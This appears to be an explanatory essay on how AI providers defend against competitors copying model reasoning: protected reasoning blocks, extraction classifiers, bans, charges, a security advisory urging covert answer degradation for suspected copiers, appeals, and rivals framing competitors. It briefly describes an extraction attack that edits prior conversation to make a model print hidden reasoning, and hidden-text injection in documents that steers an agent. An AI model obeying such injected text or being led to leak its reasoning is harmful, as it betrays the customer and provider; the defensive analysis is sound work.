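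The limits protect Claude's written reasoning, which copiers value more than its final answers. Anthropic gives this reasoning to the customer in encrypted blocks, and the customer's program sends the blocks back with each new message. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that people could edit the part of the conversation that comes before a block and get Claude to print its reasoning. On several recent models, the service now rejects such edits from accounts created since August 31, the group in which Anthropic sees the most of this abuse. On its newest models, released in November, the service rejects them from every account.

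On some models, only the account that created a reasoning block, or a linked account, can use it. If another account sends the block, the service drops it and answers without it. This makes bans more effective, because a copier can't carry collected transcripts over to new accounts. However, honest developers may need to rewrite programs that shorten long conversations or change tools partway through, and dropping blocks can greatly increase the number of output tokens.

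The classifier screens for attempts to extract the reasoning. It works in two stages, like the Anthropic system described earlier for requests for weapons information.

The sanctions are bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes less than two hours after a campaign began, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. Speed matters because a new account replaces each banned one, as Anthropic wrote of the February campaigns. At the average rate of the alleged Alibaba campaign, a campaign could still make about 53,000 exchanges in two hours.

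Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for some requests that it blocks before Claude writes anything. It charges when its classifiers detect biological risks, attempts to build competing models or attempts to extract reasoning, because it measures few false positives in those categories. It doesn't charge for blocks that concern hacking, so honest security researchers don't pay for them. The charges make repeated probing expensive for someone trying to copy a model, but if that person uses a stolen key, the key's owner gets the bill.

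Anthropic reports that these measures reduced the data taken by 90% to 99%. The figure counts reasoning tokens extracted on Anthropic's own platform, not ordinary answers, which are also useful for training. KultureGeek points out that it also doesn't show whether the copiers gave up or moved to other providers. It may also miss extraction by methods the classifier failed to recognise. Still, a fall this large is hard to explain unless the measures had some effect. Anthropic introduced several of them within weeks of each other, so the total doesn't show which one reduced extraction the most.

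The company puts the false positive rate below 0.1%. Even at that rate, mistaken blocks can add up for a customer who sends thousands of requests, and they probably fall mostly on the few people whose work resembles copying. Anthropic warns in its documentation that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the category for competing models.

The Russian-language report *Anthropic начала массово блокировать платящих пользователей при попытках обучения или дообучения* (2026) describes a possible example from November, in which a doctoral student at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology used an open model to generate training examples and Claude to run the process. The student says that Claude's service then ended sessions and switched from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 5. Anthropic hadn't commented publicly, so the cause is unknown.

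### Secretly altered answers

The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends going further and subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the suggestions include shallower reasoning, different correct routes to an answer and an inconsistent style. A provider could also send suspected copiers to a weaker model without telling them, or add controlled noise, which can make answers less accurate. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, describes the secret alterations as a measure for high-confidence cases, but the advisory's summary uses the word "suspected".

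The practical argument for secrecy is that a copier who knows an account has been downgraded will switch to another, while one who doesn't know may spend money on poor training data. But the agencies also report that the copying companies run quality checks to detect countermeasures. These companies are therefore more likely to notice a downgrade than an honest customer who trusts the service and never checks.

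Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, and 25,000 belong to copiers. If it catches 90% of the copiers and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other accounts, it will alter answers for 22,500 copiers and almost 10,000 honest customers. A customer who gets a refusal can complain or use another service, and the student in Hong Kong could at least see the switch to an older model. But a company that gets shallower reasoning without being told may pay a fraudulent invoice that the normal model would have caught. If it monitors its agents for drift, it will also get an alarm whose cause it can't find.

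The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model changes. A student the provider doesn't recognize as a researcher would get no warning. SecureWorld doubts that providers can reliably tell copiers from large customers or people running benchmarks, and notes that heavy users may now wonder whether their own answers have been altered. Unrelated customers who share reseller accounts with copiers would also get the altered answers.

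The suggested changes also differ in how much they harm honest customers. A different style or another correct explanation does little harm. Shallower reasoning, a weaker model or added noise can produce wrong answers, and an agent may act on them. Providers should tell the customer when they make these changes, as Anthropic's system for blocked requests does by naming the model that answered. This gives a copier some warning, but it also lets a wrongly suspected customer object. Protecting the model's reasoning on every account, as Anthropic does with its newest models, avoids the need to decide who is a copier.

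### Notice, explanation and appeal

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to warn users it suspects of a violation, or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. When Anthropic blocks a request, it usually gives a category and a short explanation. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, banned users can log in to appeal, and those with personal accounts can still export their data.

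Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and received 398,000 appeals, of which 42,000 (about 11%) succeeded, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). In the previous six months, 1,700 of 52,000 appeals (3%) succeeded, according to *Anthropic bans can hit teams APIs and billing separately*. The higher success rate could mean more mistaken bans, better review or different people appealing. These figures don't show what share of bans were wrong, because about 96% of banned accounts never appealed. Many of those accounts were probably fraudulent, but some honest users may also have given up.

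The invoice company could tell a customer which action it has limited, since when, what kind of behaviour led to the limit and how to object. It can keep the exact threshold secret, because an attacker who knew it could stay just below it. A notice such as "Your agent has read more bank details than usual since November 3" gives an honest customer enough to check. If someone may have hijacked the agent or taken over the account, the company should send the notice to a contact it already knows, not through the agent.

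Someone other than the person who imposed the limit should decide the appeal, and the deadline should depend on how much damage the limit is doing. A paused month-end batch needs an answer within an hour or so, while a report that is only running slowly can wait a day. Each successful appeal also gives the company a confirmed false alarm, which it can use to adjust the detector.

### Getting a rival throttled

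Strong automatic responses give people a new way to harm a competitor. Someone could send documents to a customer of the invoice company, with hidden text that makes its agent read bank details repeatedly. They could use a stolen API key to send obviously forbidden requests, or open accounts that resemble the competitor's and misbehave with them. A false report to another provider might also lead to a suspension if providers act on each other's warnings without checking them.

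The operator should therefore ask who could have produced each piece of evidence. Anyone can send an invoice, but normally only the customer can approve a payment through its own login. Evidence that an outsider could fake should lead only to narrow responses that are easy to reverse. If a document is hostile, the operator can set it aside and restart the task without it. If a key is stolen, the operator can replace it and leave the customer's other agents running. Each customer should also have a minimum allowance that no other customer can use up, so that a rival cannot slow its agents by keeping the shared service busy.
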